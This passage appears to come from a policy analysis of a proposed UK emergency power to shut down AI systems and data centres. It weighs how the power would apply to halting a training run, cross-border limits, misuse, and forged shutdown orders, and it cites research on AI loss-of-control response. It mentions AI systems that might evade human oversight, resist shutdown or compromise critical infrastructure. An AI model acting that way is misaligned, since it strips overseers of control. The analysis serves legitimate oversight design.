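- What did the model or the intruder do, and what evidence supports that account?
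- Which weakness made it possible, and has anyone tried to exploit it again since the repair?
- Where is every copy of the model, including checkpoints and test versions?
- Which outside systems did the incident reach, and has the developer warned their owners?

Someone outside the training team should check the answers before the two officers named in the contract approve the restart. Training could resume first with the outside network closed, and rollouts that use tools could follow.

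Idle chips cost about $27.4 million a day in the example, so a shorter process for false alarms would help. If the officers confirm that a request was forged or mistaken, they could restart the run after the contract's one-hour hold and finish the report later.

### Whether a model in training could set off the power

A minister could use the power only in an "AI security or operational emergency". In such an emergency, the security or operation of a relevant computer system has been compromised, an AI system has caused or contributed to the compromise, and a catastrophic risk has resulted. The risk must be reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that these conditions were met, but not proof.

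The AI system must also be "used or deployed" by a data centre, which NC12 defines as being made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers and operators of essential services. An unreleased model in training is normally available to neither group, so it probably could not trigger the shutdown power, even though the operator of the training site would have to install switches and rehearse using them.

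There are two possible ways around this. First, if a released model caused the emergency, the minister could shut down a whole data centre, including any training run inside it. Second, the bill makes large data centres an essential service. A developer that ran its own British data centre and let its staff use an unreleased model might therefore be making that model available to an essential-service operator. A court could well find that interpretation strained. It also would not cover a rented cluster, because the cloud operator supplies the machines but does not use the model.

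Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed a revised clause in the House of Lords. The clause, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), covers an emergency caused by any AI system "operating from data centres". An unreleased model that disabled hospital computers during its training rollouts could therefore trigger the power.

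But the revised clause does not give the minister a suitable way to stop that model. The minister could shut down either data centres or AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale", which an unreleased model is not. On a plain reading, the minister would have to shut down the whole data centre to stop one training run. Extending the power over AI systems to any system operating from a data centre would solve this.

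| | Commons version (NC12) | Lords version |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that can cause an emergency | Those available to many people or to essential services | Also any system operating from data centres |
| What the minister can shut down | Data centres, or AI systems available as above | Data centres, or AI systems deployed on a substantial scale |
| Who has to prepare | Data centre operators | Also companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale |
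| Penalty for failing to prepare | An offence, with no penalty stated | Up to two years in prison, a fine or both |
| An unreleased model in training | Probably cannot trigger the power | Can trigger it, but the minister may have to shut the whole site |

Both versions would bind whoever operates the data centre. In a leased building, the operator may be the landlord, so a cloud company that only rents space there might have no duty of its own.

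Neither version covers every emergency that might lead a developer to halt a run. A failure of the monitoring software would not qualify by itself, nor would a human intruder copying the weights without AI help. But the bill defines a compromise broadly. According to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), it includes anything that enables unauthorised access to a system, so stolen passwords might count before anyone used them.

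### From the Commons to the Lords

By early June, 11 other MPs had signed NC12: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. The government had not endorsed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June alongside many other amendments, as the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows. MPs voted on only three of the amendments and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 was not one of these, so it failed without a vote, and the bill went to the Lords without it.

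The Lords took up the idea after the Hugging Face break-in, which provided a much more concrete example. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists committee sittings on 1 and 3 September. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. His clause would not always let the minister act that early, because the emergency has to include an existing compromise.

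The government resisted the clause, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq. This was enough to stop the clause at that stage, because a Grand Committee does not vote and can change a bill only if nobody objects. By 4 September, the list of remaining amendments began at clause 37, well past where the shutdown power would have gone.

The government has instead concentrated on learning from incidents. On 19 October, it tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber-security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

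Accounts of the bill up to October mention no shutdown power, and Parliament is unlikely to have added one by December 2026 because the government opposed it. Peers could still have revived the clause at the Lords report stage, where they can force a vote. Even if they had won, under the clause regulations "may" give the minister the power, so the government could have chosen not to make them.

In another amendment, Kidron proposed that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, should have to approve certain AI products before their release in Britain. Developers would have to show that these products could not evade human oversight or resist shutdown. This check might come after training had finished, so it would not help to stop a run.

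The government also proposed letting a minister order a provider of an essential service to restrict, disable or remove a supplier's product if its use threatened national security, even if the supplier was abroad. This might let the minister disconnect a British hospital from a dangerous model running in Virginia, which the minister could not do under NC12. But the power is poorly suited to stopping a training run, because the developer is the data centre's customer, not its supplier.

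### Borders, neighbours and misuse

The government's objection is strongest for models that run abroad. A British minister cannot switch off an American data centre, and if a training run were split between the two countries, shutting down the British site might only interrupt it until the software restarted the job in America. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the campaign group behind NC12, makes a narrower case for the power. He said on X that it would help if someone used British data centres for cyber attacks, or if a company was developing superintelligent AI "on UK soil". The clause could work in those cases if the whole run was in Britain.

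Mark Boost, who heads the British cloud company Civo, supports the power but told ITPro that it "only solves half the problem". He argues that Britain's reliance on foreign technology companies gives them, and foreign governments, a kill switch of their own. Civo would benefit if customers left its foreign rivals, but the American government had already decided to withdraw foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, an example that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited in the June debate.

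A contract can apply across borders more easily than a minister's order. A developer with sites in Britain and America could agree the same halt procedure with both operators and have them shut down the machines at the same time.

Harm to neighbouring customers is a more serious objection. Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres underpin "almost all economic activity", and noted that most British ones are in Greater London. According to Westminster Brief, the minister who introduced the bill in the Lords in July gave NHS patient records and financial systems as examples of what data centres support. Shutting down a shared site could therefore disrupt the essential services that the power is supposed to protect.

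Under NC12, the minister could order the shutdown of a single AI system instead of a whole building, but would not have to try that milder option first. The government's proposed orders about suppliers would have to be necessary and proportionate, and NC12 could include the same test.

The High Court's power to order compensation, which supporters can also cite, applies when officials use separate enforcement powers against an operator they suspect of breaching its duties. An operator that immediately obeyed a mistaken shutdown order would have no express right to compensation under the clause, although it could still challenge the order through ordinary judicial review. This gives operators a reason to hesitate, which an emergency power should not do.

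A government might also misuse the power, for example by closing a site to pressure a company it disliked. NC12 would require the minister to report to Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and to try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Checking the decision afterwards is reasonable for an emergency power, but a week is a long time for a company to be without its data centre.

Attackers could target the shutdown switches. In the same June debate, the chair of Parliament's national security committee warned that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. A hostile state would have more to gain from access to a line that carries shutdown orders to Britain's largest data centres. The regulations could reduce this risk by requiring that a person receive and check each order, and that the line have no direct connection to the breakers. This would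 add a few minutes to a genuine shutdown, but a forged message could not cut a site's power by itself.

### What researchers ask of cloud operators

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI, proposes much heavier requirements for operators than NC12 because it plans for governments to halt dangerous AI work at many sites. It proposes moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centres, so officials would know where to send a shutdown order. Neither version of the British clause expressly requires operators to record which sites hold large numbers of AI chips.

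*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on the steps before a shutdown: detecting a loss of control, warning people who can act, and containing the system. Most of this work falls to governments and developers. A cloud operator would mainly need to know who may call it and what to do when they call, which is also the purpose of NC12's secure channels.

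*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examines China's emergency system, which has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The paper concentrates on the first two and suggests that developers' safety policies could be used in them, with tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards planned in advance. Cutting off hardware belongs to the response phase, so the paper is less useful to cloud operators.

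All three studies examine policy or engineering options, and none seems to report an exercise in which a cloud operator shut down a training cluster on request. The shutdown times needed for NC12's regulations, from the first call to the last rack losing power, would have to come from the operators' own drills.
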